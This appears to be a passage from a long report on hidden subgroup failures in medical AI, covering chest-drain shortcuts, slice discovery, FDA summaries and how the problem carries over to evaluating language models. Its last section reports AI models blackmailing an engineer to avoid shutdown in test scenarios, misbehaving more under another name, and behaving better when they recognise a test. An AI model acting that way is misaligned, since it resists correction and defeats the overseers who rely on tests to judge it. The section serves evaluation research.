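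They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's score and the correct answer (1 or 0). A pneumothorax with a score of 0.3, for example, contributes (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. Small clusters can do badly by chance, so they estimated a range for each cluster's Brier score and called a cluster the worst only if even the favourable end of its range was worse than the others'.

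The best and worst clusters contained different shares of films with drains. The paper says that the badly classified pneumothorax films had drains more often than average and the badly classified healthy films had them less often, which is the opposite of what a drain shortcut would produce. This is probably a mistake, because the paper also reports that films with drains consistently received higher scores in both sexes, with or without a pneumothorax.

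Drains were not equally common in men and women.

| Films | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

This difference alone could produce a gap in performance. On films with the CheXpert percentages, a model that detected only drains would have an AUROC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women. It would do worse on men because drains are more common in men without a pneumothorax than in women without one.

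Olesen and colleagues tested this explanation on CheXpert, training on ten random splits of the data. With the natural mix of drains, AUROC differed significantly between men and women (p < 0.001). When they gave both sexes the same share of drains in the test set, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). They conclude that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the gap.

That conclusion is reasonable, but a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the gap has gone. Patients with drains also differ in other ways, and the team saw differences in other diseases between the clusters. The drain labels came partly from non-experts, and the share of drains in ChestX-ray14 was much lower than in the original audit. Even so, the result gives developers something specific to fix, and adding more women to the training set would not remove a gap caused by drains.

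The team then applied the same search to atelectasis. They looked through the best and worst clusters and suspected that ECG wires were involved. Because of the search, they only had to label 400 films to check this, 100 from each cluster. Among films without atelectasis, 95% of those in the worst cluster showed ECG wires, compared with 10% in the best. Among films with atelectasis, 50% of those in the worst cluster showed them, compared with 99% in the best. This is the pattern to expect if ECG wires raise the model's score. But the researchers didn't remove the wires or balance the test set for them, so the model may instead be responding to something else that is common in monitored patients.

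### Subgroups that patient records miss

Hospitals usually check a model's performance by age, sex and other recorded characteristics. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tested whether slice discovery could reveal larger differences in performance. They used a version of Domino that doesn't need the correct diagnoses, so a hospital could run it on new X-rays.

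They first tested the algorithm on a problem with a known answer. They added two artificial marks to CheXpert films, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and made both more common on films showing an enlarged heart. Comparing performance only between films with and without the lines missed a much larger gap caused by the tag. The algorithm found groups that matched the different combinations of marks without being given labels for the marks.

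In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (October 2026), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues reported a fuller analysis of unaltered films. They formed 15 groups using one set of films, then assigned 22,281 test films to those groups. The model's task was again to detect an enlarged heart.

| Measure | Range across discovered groups | Range across recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
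| Accuracy | 0.61–0.92 | 0.80–0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10–0.98 | 0.39–0.60 |
| AUROC | 0.67–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |

This comparison exaggerates the advantage of slice discovery, because the algorithm used the model's own predictions to form the groups. If we put every film that a model flags in one group, the model's sensitivity in that group will be 100% and its specificity 0%, however good the model is. The worst of the 15 groups is similar. Its films share high scores and no other known characteristic, and the model's sensitivity on them is 98% and its specificity 2%. It is also the only group whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the remaining films. Using separate test films doesn't solve this problem, because the algorithm also used the predictions to assign those films to groups.

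Some of the groups still gave useful leads. The second-worst group contained many films showing pacemakers. When Bissoto and colleagues used membership of this group as the label for worst-group training, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on the pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test films had pacemaker labels, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

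Other groups had no obvious explanation. Two consisted largely of films with support devices, but sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other, and nothing in the records explained the difference. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that hospitals could still send films from such groups to a specialist.

The groups also depend on which network supplies the features, so a single search gives only one of many possible ways to divide the films. None of the 15 groups found using a general CLIP network was linked to lung disease, while four of those found using a version trained on biomedical images were. The gaps in performance were about the same size with both networks.

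In *Fairness Beyond Demographics* (May 2026), Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues used groups based on appearance to train models, not only to test them. They clustered skin images and mammograms by their features, then applied existing fairness methods to the clusters instead of to groups defined by age, sex or skin type. With the best method, the average AUROC gap between demographic groups fell from 0.082 to 0.067, and overall AUROC rose slightly, from 0.901 to 0.905. The gap also shrank with four of the other five methods, but grew with one.

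It isn't clear why this works. Masroor and colleagues prove that improving the worst cluster limits the average error in every demographic group, but only if each demographic group is made up of whole clusters. Their clusters don't meet this condition. One, for example, was 49% men and 51% women. The study didn't include chest X-rays, so it is unknown whether the method would help patients without a drain.

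### When the features don't separate the subgroup

Clustering can find a subgroup only if the features distinguish its films from the rest. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* argues that a model's own features are especially likely to miss such differences, because training makes a network ignore variation that doesn't help with the diagnosis. A change in image quality could therefore lower performance but barely change the features. This objection is weaker for chest drains, since a network that uses them as a shortcut has to represent them in its features.

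The study instead clusters films by the balance of fine detail and broad shapes in each image. The researchers tested this on models for three findings other than pneumothorax. AUROC varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same sizes with the same mix of diagnoses, sometimes nearly twice as much. But the films came from four collections, and the random groups weren't matched by collection, so the clusters may partly reflect which hospital took the film. A radiologist would also find the clusters hard to name, because the differences between them aren't readily visible.

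### Testing a group and naming it

A group chosen for its errors needs checking on new films, as in a human audit. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 80% in each of 15 groups, with 40 positive films per group. The measured sensitivity in a group then has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and the lowest of the 15 will average around 69%. On new films, the same group would probably score about 80%. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding misleading cues in text classifiers, guards against this by searching one part of the data and keeping only the patterns that are still significant in another.

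Even when a model really does perform poorly on a group, people may describe the group incorrectly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), 15 computer science students looked at groups of everyday photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or broccoli. Some groups came from Domino, some from another algorithm, PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of the model's errors. For each group, the students described the kind of picture on which they thought the model did badly. The researchers then gathered up to 40 pictures that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that object.

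They found enough pictures to test 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% of these were correct. The share correct was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors, but only Domino was significantly better than random. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups the algorithms produced.

A description was no more likely to be correct if it fitted most of the pictures in a group. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures shown, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the errors within a larger category. For example, a group might consist entirely of giraffes behind fences, even though the model correctly detects most other giraffes behind fences.

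The students weren't experts on the pictures, and a radiologist would probably recognise a drain more reliably than the students recognised what their groups had in common. But the same mistake is possible with X-rays. Bissoto and colleagues describe one of their 15 groups as men with a high body mass index, report a sensitivity of 10% for it, and suggest that doctors assess such patients without relying on the model. Yet in the same study, sensitivity was 47% for patients with a body mass index above 40 and 48% for men, about the same as for everyone. The study doesn't give a figure for all men with a high body mass index, which a hospital would need before acting on the suggestion.

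*HiBug2* (2025) notes that these methods have no standard evaluation, partly because people may describe the same group very differently. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that the groups may mean little to clinicians, and proposes tying them to characteristics that people can interpret.

A cluster of untreated pneumothorax films is hard to name because a person looking at it has to notice that there are no drains. *LADDER* (2024) uses a network trained on images and text to find failing subgroups. It defines such a subgroup by a feature that its members lack, and gives pneumothorax without a drain as an example. Olesen and colleagues compared the worst cluster with the best, which also makes a missing drain easier to notice.

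## What regulators and reporting guidelines ask about subgroups

A company that wants to sell pneumothorax software in the United States usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the 510(k) procedure, the company compares its product with one already on the market, called the predicate, and the FDA decides whether the two are "substantially equivalent". The FDA also publishes a summary in which the company describes the product and its tests. Hospitals can read these summaries before buying, so it matters whether they would reveal that a product depends on chest drains to detect pneumothorax.

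### Seven clearance summaries

The products below are triage tools, which move suspicious films up the reading queue. Innolitics, a firm that advises companies on FDA submissions, keeps copies of most of the summaries online, including *HealthPNX*. The other two summaries are on the FDA website.

| Product and company | Cleared | Films (with pneumothorax) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Separate results for | Source |
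|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPNX, Zebra Medical Vision | 2019 | 588 (146) | 93.2% | 93.0% | none | Innolitics |
| Critical Care Suite, GE | 2019 | 804 (376) | 84.3% | 93.5% | size | Innolitics |
| AIMI-Triage CXR PTX, RADLogics | 2020 | 300 (not given) | 92% | 90% | film collection, image resolution | Innolitics |
| CXR Triage Pneumothorax, Annalise.ai | 2022 | 949 (413) | 93.9% | 92.2% | tension pneumothorax | Innolitics |
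| BriefCase, Aidoc | 2022 | 619 (139) | 94.2% | 90.8% | none | Innolitics |
| qXR-PTX-PE, Qure.ai | 2023 | 613 (201) | 94.5% | 96.4% | sex, age | FDA |
| SmartChest, Milvue | 2024 | 300 (not given) | 92.7% | 97.3% | none | FDA |

None of the seven summaries separates films with a chest drain from those without one, or mentions excluding films with drains. Qure.ai comes closest, listing "presence of hardware" among the complications in its test films, but it doesn't count those films or give results for them. Annalise.ai tested both upright and supine patients and pooled the results. GE reports, without figures, that performance was consistent whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, which roughly indicates the patient's position.

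Only GE split its results by size. Its product found 96.3% of large pneumothoraces and 75.0% of small ones. Together with the overall sensitivity, these figures imply about 164 large cases and 212 small ones, so roughly 53 of the 59 missed cases were small. GE's predicate, HealthPNX, had an overall sensitivity of 93% and no results by size. GE's overall sensitivity was lower, but it would also have been 93% if small cases had made up only 15% of its positives. A company that tests more hard cases can therefore look worse than its competitors, even if it reports those cases separately.

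The time saving that Irmici and colleagues describe, from 69 minutes to 8, also seems to come from HealthPNX's test. Three radiologists read the films twice, once in order of arrival and once with the flagged films first. Without drain labels, nobody can tell how much of the saving was for patients whose doctors already knew the diagnosis.

RADLogics reported a sensitivity of 97.6% on films labelled "NIH", which presumably come from ChestX-ray14, and 85.3% on films from PadChest. The percentages fit two misses among 82 pneumothoraces in the NIH films and eleven among 75 in the PadChest films. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Drains are one possible reason, since most pneumothorax films in ChestX-ray14 show one. The NIH cases may also have been larger, or the company may have trained its model on other films from the same collection. Labelling these 157 films for drains would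 have taken little time and might have ruled out one of these explanations.

Aidoc described its negative films in more detail than the other companies did. It used the original reports to assign each of the 444 films chosen as negatives to one category. It classed 270 as entirely normal, 117 as showing some other lung disease and only three as "post-op". Chest surgery is a common reason for having a drain without a pneumothorax, so the test may have included very few patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. By comparison, 13% of the Munich controls had a drain.

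The negatives could still include more films with drains than the list shows. A film taken after surgery could have been listed under "lung pathologies", and the final analysis had 480 negatives, not 444. At least 36 of them must have been films that the company first chose as positives but on which the reviewing radiologists saw no pneumothorax. These could include films with a drain still in place after the air had gone.

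### What a summary can leave out

Annalise.ai's summary covers 949 films from four US hospital sites and gives specificity only as an overall figure, 92.2%. Hillis and colleagues later reported on 985 films from four US hospitals, with nearly the same numbers of positives and negatives, so the two tests probably used largely the same films. Their study gave separate results for films with chest drains, and the product flagged about half of the drained films that had no pneumothorax. No hospital could have guessed this from the overall specificity in the summary.

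The FDA can ask for analyses that don't appear in the public summary, so a missing result is weak evidence that a company never did the analysis. The other six companies may have some on file. But a hospital can't use unpublished results to choose between products.

Splitting the results by sex and age, as Qure.ai did, can also reveal an unexplained subgroup. The AUROC was 0.987 for men and 0.993 for women, which the company describes as consistent. It was 0.925 for the 37 films with no recorded sex, a difference the company doesn't discuss. With so few films, the confidence interval runs from 0.85 to 1, so the difference could easily be chance. It could also mean that the films with missing records came from a hospital with different patients or equipment.

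Some companies narrow their product's official use instead of reporting on the hard cases. Innolitics' *ClearRead Xray Pneumothorax* describes a Riverain Technologies product whose stated use covers only pneumothoraces of 5 mm or more. Innolitics' *EFAI ChestSuite XR Pneumothorax Assessment System* describes one limited to X-rays taken from back to front, normally with the patient standing. This restriction probably excludes many patients with drains, since they are often in bed. A company could also explicitly exclude patients who already have a drain, but it would still need to show that its product works on everyone else.

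Riverain could have tested this fairly easily. It took some of its test films from MIMIC-CXR, according to Innolitics, and researchers have already used the reports in that collection to find films with drains.

### What the American rules require

The federal rule for triage software, section 892.2080 (reproduced by Innolitics), already comes close to requiring a test on untreated patients. The test films must include enough cases from "important cohorts" to estimate performance in each one, with a confidence interval. The rule's examples include groups defined by clinically relevant confounders, associated diseases and how the image was taken. The product's labelling, which includes its instructions, must summarise results by relevant confounders and describe situations in which the product may fail.

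These duties are binding, but the rule doesn't mention drains or treatment, so the company and the FDA's reviewers must decide which cohorts matter. A chest drain seems an obvious candidate, since it affects both the model's score and how useful a flag is. A hospital should therefore ask for the full labelling, which is supposed to include results by subgroup, rather than rely on the public summary.

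The rule's examples of confounders for the labelling are the characteristics of the lesion and organ, the stage of disease, and the imaging equipment. They don't include sex or age, the two characteristics by which Qure.ai split its results. Demographic results are useful in themselves, but they can reveal a drain problem only indirectly. Olesen and colleagues needed a separate search to find that drains explained much of a gap between men and women.

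Section 892.2090, which applies to software that helps a reader detect or diagnose disease, adds patient demographics, medical history and the user's experience to the examples. Treatment with a chest drain is part of a patient's medical history, so this wording comes closer to covering drains.

GE got clearance under this second rule in 2023 for a later version of its product, which also marks where the air is. The summary, which Innolitics reproduces, describes 804 test films, apparently the same ones as in 2019. Only one of the two hospital sites could supply patients' age and sex. GE again reported results by pneumothorax size but not by whether a chest drain was present, although it had developed the model partly on NIH films.

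GE also asked ten readers to assess 400 of the films with and without the software. Their average AUROC rose from 0.768 to 0.913 with it. Nurse practitioners improved by 0.241, while radiologists improved by 0.024, which was not statistically significant. These results help a hospital decide who should use the product. Separate results for patients with and without a chest drain would have been just as useful, because a drain strongly suggests a pneumothorax and the readers may have improved mainly on patients who already had one in place.

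The numerical targets in the summaries apply to the whole test set. GE and Annalise.ai both cite an AUROC above 0.95 as a requirement for this type of product, and Annalise.ai adds a sensitivity and specificity above 80%. In the imaginary test set, 80 of the 100 positive films show a drain. A product that ranks all 80 above every negative film needs an AUROC of just over 0.75 on the cases without a drain to pass 0.95 overall. It could also pass the sensitivity target by finding all 80 cases with a drain and one of the 20 without.

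Comparing a product with its predicate does little to close this gap. HealthPNX's predicate was a product that sorts mammograms for suspected breast cancer, so HealthPNX had no earlier result on untreated pneumothorax to match. GE and RADLogics then used HealthPNX as their predicate. If the first company in such a chain doesn't report results for a subgroup, the next has none to compare its own with.

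The FDA also publishes guidance, including a January 2025 draft on AI-enabled device software that recommends evaluating performance in subgroups. Guidance doesn't bind companies the way the two rules do.

Public summaries of other AI products have often lacked subgroup results as well. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) examined the summaries of 130 devices and found that only 17 reported considering performance in demographic subgroups. They also trained pneumothorax models on films from one hospital and tested them on films from two others, where performance dropped. Comparing results between hospitals can reveal a problem, as RADLogics' comparison between collections did, but finding the cause requires labels for features such as drains.

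### European law and reporting checklists

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence that a product works for its intended purpose and patients, but it doesn't list subgroups for pneumothorax software. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most medical software that needs an outside assessment, though the EU postponed these duties in 2026. Under them, developers must test on data that represent the people the system is meant to be used on, and the instructions must include performance for specific groups of people where appropriate. Patients with a drain could count as such a group, but the Act, much like the American rules, doesn't specify whether they do.

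Researchers who publish a study face softer requirements. Reporting checklists are recommendations unless a journal insists on them, and they differ in what they would have revealed about chest drains:

- CLAIM, for AI in medical imaging, asks for an analysis of the cases that the model got wrong.
- CONSORT-AI, for randomised trials, asks for the results of any error analysis, or a justification if there was none.
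- TRIPOD+AI, for prediction models, asks for performance in key subgroups and gives sociodemographic ones as an example.
- STARD, the checklist for diagnostic studies that STARD-AI extends, asks how severe the disease was in the patients and for any analysis of how accuracy varied.

The first two are most likely to expose the drain gap, because the radiologist found it through an error analysis. That still depends on who looks at the errors. An engineer might sort the missed films by brightness or hospital and never notice that they had no drains. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers would report drains if they thought of them, but could otherwise comply by reporting age and sex. A study of ChestX-ray14 could satisfy STARD without drain labels, since researchers have to report analyses of variation only if they carried them out.

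Unlike these checklists, the ACR specification is specific to pneumothorax. It defines five outputs for the software: whether there is a pneumothorax, how wide the gap is in millimetres, which side it is on, whether it is small, moderate or large, and whether the film shows a drain. A product with the fifth output would give a hospital most of what it needs to check the others by drain status. However, the specification is voluntary, and the FDA cleared all seven products in the table either after Imaging Technology News reported on the specification's use in the SIIM-ACR competition or only shortly before.

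### Should clearance depend on subgroup tests?

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded in 2020 that regulators should not certify models for use without careful testing for hidden stratification. They could easily imagine a regulator approving a pneumothorax model on its overall result, because the test films would look like, and in one sense would be, a fair sample of the hospital's pneumothorax patients.

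Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon describe an imaginary cancer detector that finds 95% of cancers, the same share that doctors find. Of all the cancers, 5% are an aggressive type in which any delay shortens the patient's life, and doctors learn to be especially alert to it. The model could miss every case of this type and still find 95% of cancers overall, so a regulator who compared only the overall rates would see no difference between the model and the doctors.

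Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon propose that regulators ask for results on a short list of high-risk subgroups for each task, which for pneumothorax would include cases without a drain. They argue that this would fit the existing system, and the wording of the FDA's rules supports that. Developers would know the list in advance and could choose a different task if they couldn't find enough cases. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon regard this as a stopgap. They think the riskiest systems need randomised trials, but doubt that regulators will demand them.

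Cost is a serious obstacle to testing a long list of subgroups, but not to testing drains alone. The 2020 paper states that testing would take substantial effort and that cost is likely to limit methods that rely on clinicians. But if a radiologist needs ten seconds to check a film for a drain and costs $100 an hour, the rate that Saab and colleagues assumed, labelling all 949 films in Annalise.ai's test would cost about $260, or $790 with three radiologists. That is far less than the cost of collecting the films and having several radiologists establish the diagnosis.

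Finding more cases costs more than labelling the ones a company already has. A test needs about 120 undrained pneumothoraces to have a good chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. In the study by Hillis and colleagues, two-thirds of the pneumothorax films had no drain. If the same were true of the other tests, GE would have had about 250 undrained cases, Qure.ai about 135, and Zebra and Aidoc fewer than 100 each. If only 37% of positives had no drain, as in the official ChestX-ray14 test set, Aidoc would have had about 50. Some companies would therefore have to search for extra cases. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon expect this to cost little compared with developing the product, because a company would need extra cases for only a few subgroups.

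Multiple comparisons are harder to deal with, and much depends on how the regulator words the test. Suppose a product fails if it does significantly worse in any subgroup. Even if it works equally well in ten separate subgroups, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look different at the usual 5% level. The rule would also favor small tests, because a company with only 20 undrained cases would rarely find a significant difference.

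The regulator could instead require the whole confidence interval for sensitivity in a subgroup to be above some minimum, such as 80%. A small test would then be less likely to pass, which gives the company a reason to collect more cases. If the true sensitivity is 90%, about 110 cases give roughly an 80% chance of passing. But a product with that sensitivity in five separate subgroups of that size would pass all five only about a third of the time. Companies could collect more cases, or regulators could require only a few subgroups to pass and treat the others as leads to follow up.

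A short list of subgroups makes sense for pneumothorax, and it should include drain status. Drain status is easy to label, is known to affect many models, and separates the patients a triage tool is meant to help from those whose doctors already know about the pneumothorax. The list should probably include pneumothorax size too, since otherwise nobody could tell whether a model scored low on undrained films because the drain was missing or because the disease was fainter.

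Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon ask for results on pneumothoraces without a drain. Annalise.ai's product would have done well on that test, but its weakness was false alarms on films with a drain and no pneumothorax. A regulator would also have to ask for specificity on those films, and companies would have to include enough of them in their tests. Hillis and colleagues had 47 such films, and Aidoc's list of negatives suggests that some tests may have had only a handful.

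## The comparison with evaluating general-purpose AI systems

A regulator can write a short list of subgroups for pneumothorax software because the software does one job. The language models behind chatbots and AI agents do thousands, and developers usually compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce an overall score. The drain case seems to show on a small scale how such scores can mislead. Easy cases dominate the test, so the average hides poor performance on harder ones, including those where a mistake does the most harm.

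### Who draws the comparison

Only a few writers link the two problems directly. Fel and colleagues, who studied drains through a model's internal features, grouped the drain shortcut with chatbots' excessive agreement with their users. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, compares a failure of language models with hidden stratification.

Other sources make a looser comparison that doesn't mention drains. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* compares language models that learn exploits in training to an image model that flags scans from hospitals with many cancer patients. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists shortcuts in text, photographs and medical data together.

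The underlying ideas are older. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts across several fields of deep learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes models that perform equally well on a test but behave differently in use. Two of the networks that Saab and colleagues trained on pneumothorax films nearly fit this description, with similar overall AUROCs but very different AUROCs on misaligned films.

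In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argue against relying on averages for AI in general. One of their examples is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but was wrong on 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Testing it only on light-skinned faces would have raised its score without changing the system. They also cite BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, whose overall score gives a task about sports as much weight as one about cause and effect.

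### Do easy cases dominate the tests?

There is fairly good evidence that language models do better on medical cases when much of the diagnostic work has already been done. A film with a drain is easy because somebody has already made the diagnosis, and a written case that includes all the test results is easy for a similar reason. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a test of 21 language models, which did better with full clinical information than at listing possible diagnoses when information was scarce. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the researchers revealed 29 standard cases in stages and had medical students score the answers at each stage. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may have narrowed the difference. Scarce information also makes a case harder for doctors,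 just as a small pneumothorax is harder to see with or without a drain.

The text of a question can also provide a shortcut. When Gu (2025) removed the images from medical questions that were supposed to require them, GPT-5's score fell only from 81% to 68%, so the text must have been enough to answer many of them. Relying on the text isn't always a fault, since a patient's history is real evidence, but it means the score doesn't measure how well the model reads images.

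Tests for social bias can have marked cases too. Many name a person's group outright, which makes the topic obvious. *What's Not Said Still Hurts* (2025) replaced group names with descriptions that only implied them. More advanced models, such as GPT-4o, showed less bias than weaker ones when the question named the group and more when it didn't. A developer who used only questions that named the group would have concluded that bias was shrinking.

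Users can also make real cases harder than test cases. AIhub's *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026) cites research in which language models acting as medical assistants scored 95% in evaluation and 34% in deployment. The article attributes such gaps to unstated assumptions about what the conversations look like and how people behave.

This premise fits safety tests less well. Their designers often build scenarios to elicit misbehavior, so the cases are unusually hard rather than easy. The concern with these tests is that they may leave out situations nobody thought of.

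### What an average hides

The arithmetic is the same as for drains. Suppose 1% of the requests to a medical chatbot describe an emergency, and two models fail at these rates:

| | Ordinary requests | Emergencies | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Model B | 0.3% | 10% | 0.4% |

A benchmark with the same mix would rate the models as equal, although A fails in three times as many emergencies.

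Real results show a milder version of this. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 1,200 scenarios where they talked to simulated patients and used tools to book appointments and handle prescriptions. A panel of language models scored each conversation on six dimensions. The four frontier models look interchangeable overall, with scores between 4.16 and 4.25 out of 5. But their pass rates for triage, or judging how urgent a patient's problem is, ranged from 76% to 88%. The tested models often carried out administrative requests without first asking about symptoms.

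Rankings can change as well as scores. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorts benchmark questions by subject and skill, and reports that the order of 29.5% of model pairs reversed between science questions and questions on art and sports. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, describes a more extreme result from MIT. Researchers there trained thousands of models and searched a second hospital's chest X-rays for cases on which the best models from the first hospital did worst. For some models, these cases made up as much as 75% of the patients, though those models' average performance at the second hospital was still high. Because the researchers were looking for reversals, 75% is closer to a worst case than a typical one. They found similar reversals in hate-speech detection.

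Triage and science questions aren't strictly hidden subgroups, because the benchmark's makers labelled them, and anyone who reads past the overall score can see the difference. These results support the claim that averages conceal failures, but they can't be used to estimate how many failures lie in unlabelled groups.

### Are the hidden cases the costly ones?

The most directly relevant study, by Shin, used 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax. Four language models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when instructed to report everything significant, but much less often when instructed to give a detailed work-up of the nodule.

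| Model | Dangerous finding reported during the nodule work-up |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

A test that scored only the nodule work-up would miss all of this. Splitting its results into subgroups wouldn't reveal the failure either, because the test doesn't score the part that failed. In that respect the problem is worse than the one with chest drains.

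Shin also told the models to report only the nodule, and none of them reported the dangerous finding. That result is weak evidence of a fault, because the models followed the instruction. The work-up result is more worrying, because any doctor who asks about a nodule would want to know about a tension pneumothorax. However, the cases came from templates, and one flagship model in the wider study reliably reported the danger anyway.

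This does not show that the cases where a miss does the most harm are generally the hidden ones. Chest drains link the two because they mark a patient as treated, and treatment makes a missed pneumothorax less serious. General-purpose systems have no single mechanism like this, so evaluators need to argue for the link separately for each use.

### Training on cases like the test

The closest parallel to the drain experiments is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). It studied a test that puts a model in a fictional dilemma and offers it an unethical way to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option in 22% of runs, averaged over three such scenarios.

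The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material. Yet training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

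The researchers then tried training examples that were less like the test, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. These examples produced the same improvement as the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also had the best overall misbehaviour score in an older version of the audit.

Weng and colleagues had seen a similar effect with chest drains. Biased training raised a network's score only on test films with the same bias. They knew which cue had raised the score because they had introduced it themselves, but nobody has identified an equivalent cue in the dilemmas, where the model may have learned to recognise a type of plot.

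Anthropic's released models also fit the pattern, but less clearly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models, though these models differ in many other ways. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their audits can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they didn't test.

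### Where the comparison breaks down

*Testbed evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, advises anyone using a small test case to track which features it shares with the real problem. In both the chest drain case and language-model benchmarks, an average score can hide poor performance on a subgroup, but the benchmarks lack much of what made the drain problem tractable.

A radiologist can name the drain and label it on each film in seconds, but there is no agreed list of the situations a general-purpose system will meet, and no obvious body to draw one up. *AM-Bench* (2026) is perhaps the nearest thing to schema completion. It offers a single taxonomy of misaligned behaviour by AI agents, which could be complete without covering the circumstances that trigger that behaviour.

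Evaluators also don't know how much weight to give each kind of request to a chatbot, whereas the right weights for a pneumothorax tool's cases are clear enough. A chatbot's users ask for everything from recipes to medical advice, and the mix changes as people find new uses.

A trained classifier normally gives the same film the same score every time, whereas a language model can answer the same prompt well nine times and badly the tenth. If a prompt fails 2% of the time, the probability of seeing no failures in ten tries is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, yet a million uses would produce about 20,000 failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tries to predict which apparently safe prompts most need repeated testing. For two small models, the top-ranked 10% of prompts contained 25% and 19% of the failures that later appeared, so most of the failures were in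 lower-ranked prompts.

The most serious difference is that a language model may recognise that it is being tested. *Balancing rigor and utility* reports an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which subtracting an internal direction linked to awareness of being tested raised measured misalignment from 0% to 8%. Changing a model's internals can have other effects, so 8% may not be the true rate either, but the result is good reason to distrust the 0%.

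Signs that a system is being tested would work somewhat like a chest drain, as a feature of the case that changes the output. But pneumothorax archives contain films without drains, and the original audit needed only to separate them out. If all tests show these signs and real tasks don't, evaluators have no test cases without the signs to separate out, so every subgroup of their results will have the same flaw.

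### Which audit methods carry over

The practice of publishing results for each case applies almost unchanged to general-purpose AI systems. Burnell and colleagues recommend it even when nobody has labelled the cases, because other researchers can add labels later, as Oakden-Rayner did for drains. They cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results, and name HELM, a benchmark for language models, as an exception.

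Error audits also work for general-purpose systems, and may be easier there, since anyone who knows the subject can read a transcript. For *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), clinicians reviewed models' answers to medical questions and helped build a taxonomy of errors. But an audit like this depends on finding errors, so it reveals little when a model behaves well only because it recognises the test.

Changing one feature at a time is far easier in text than on an X-ray. Kutasov and colleagues needed no radiologist or diffusion model to change the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the name wasn't Claude. Someone still has to think of the feature to change. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* argues that a test set should also contain misleading cues, because a benchmark without them can't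 show whether a model ignores them.

Schema completion works only when the AI system has a narrow task. The 102 criteria in *PatientAgentBench* are a workable list for a primary-care assistant, and a hospital could add to them. Slice discovery can run on text, but describing what a group of conversations has in common is likely to be at least as hard as doing so for a group of chest X-rays.

A useful test of a pneumothorax model needs only about 120 undrained cases, but testing a general-purpose AI system for rare harmful actions takes far more. To be 95% confident that a harmful action occurs less than once in 10,000 tasks, an evaluator needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure, and those tasks have to resemble real use. Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty of meeting this last requirement in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, where it calls its automated audits only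 proxies for misalignment in the real world.

Auditors can test their methods on deliberately planted failures. *AuditBench* (2026) does this with language models that have hidden behaviours, much as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried k-means clustering on subgroups they already knew about. A method that can't find a planted failure is unlikely to find a natural one. Success is less informative, because natural failures may look nothing like the ones researchers thought to plant.
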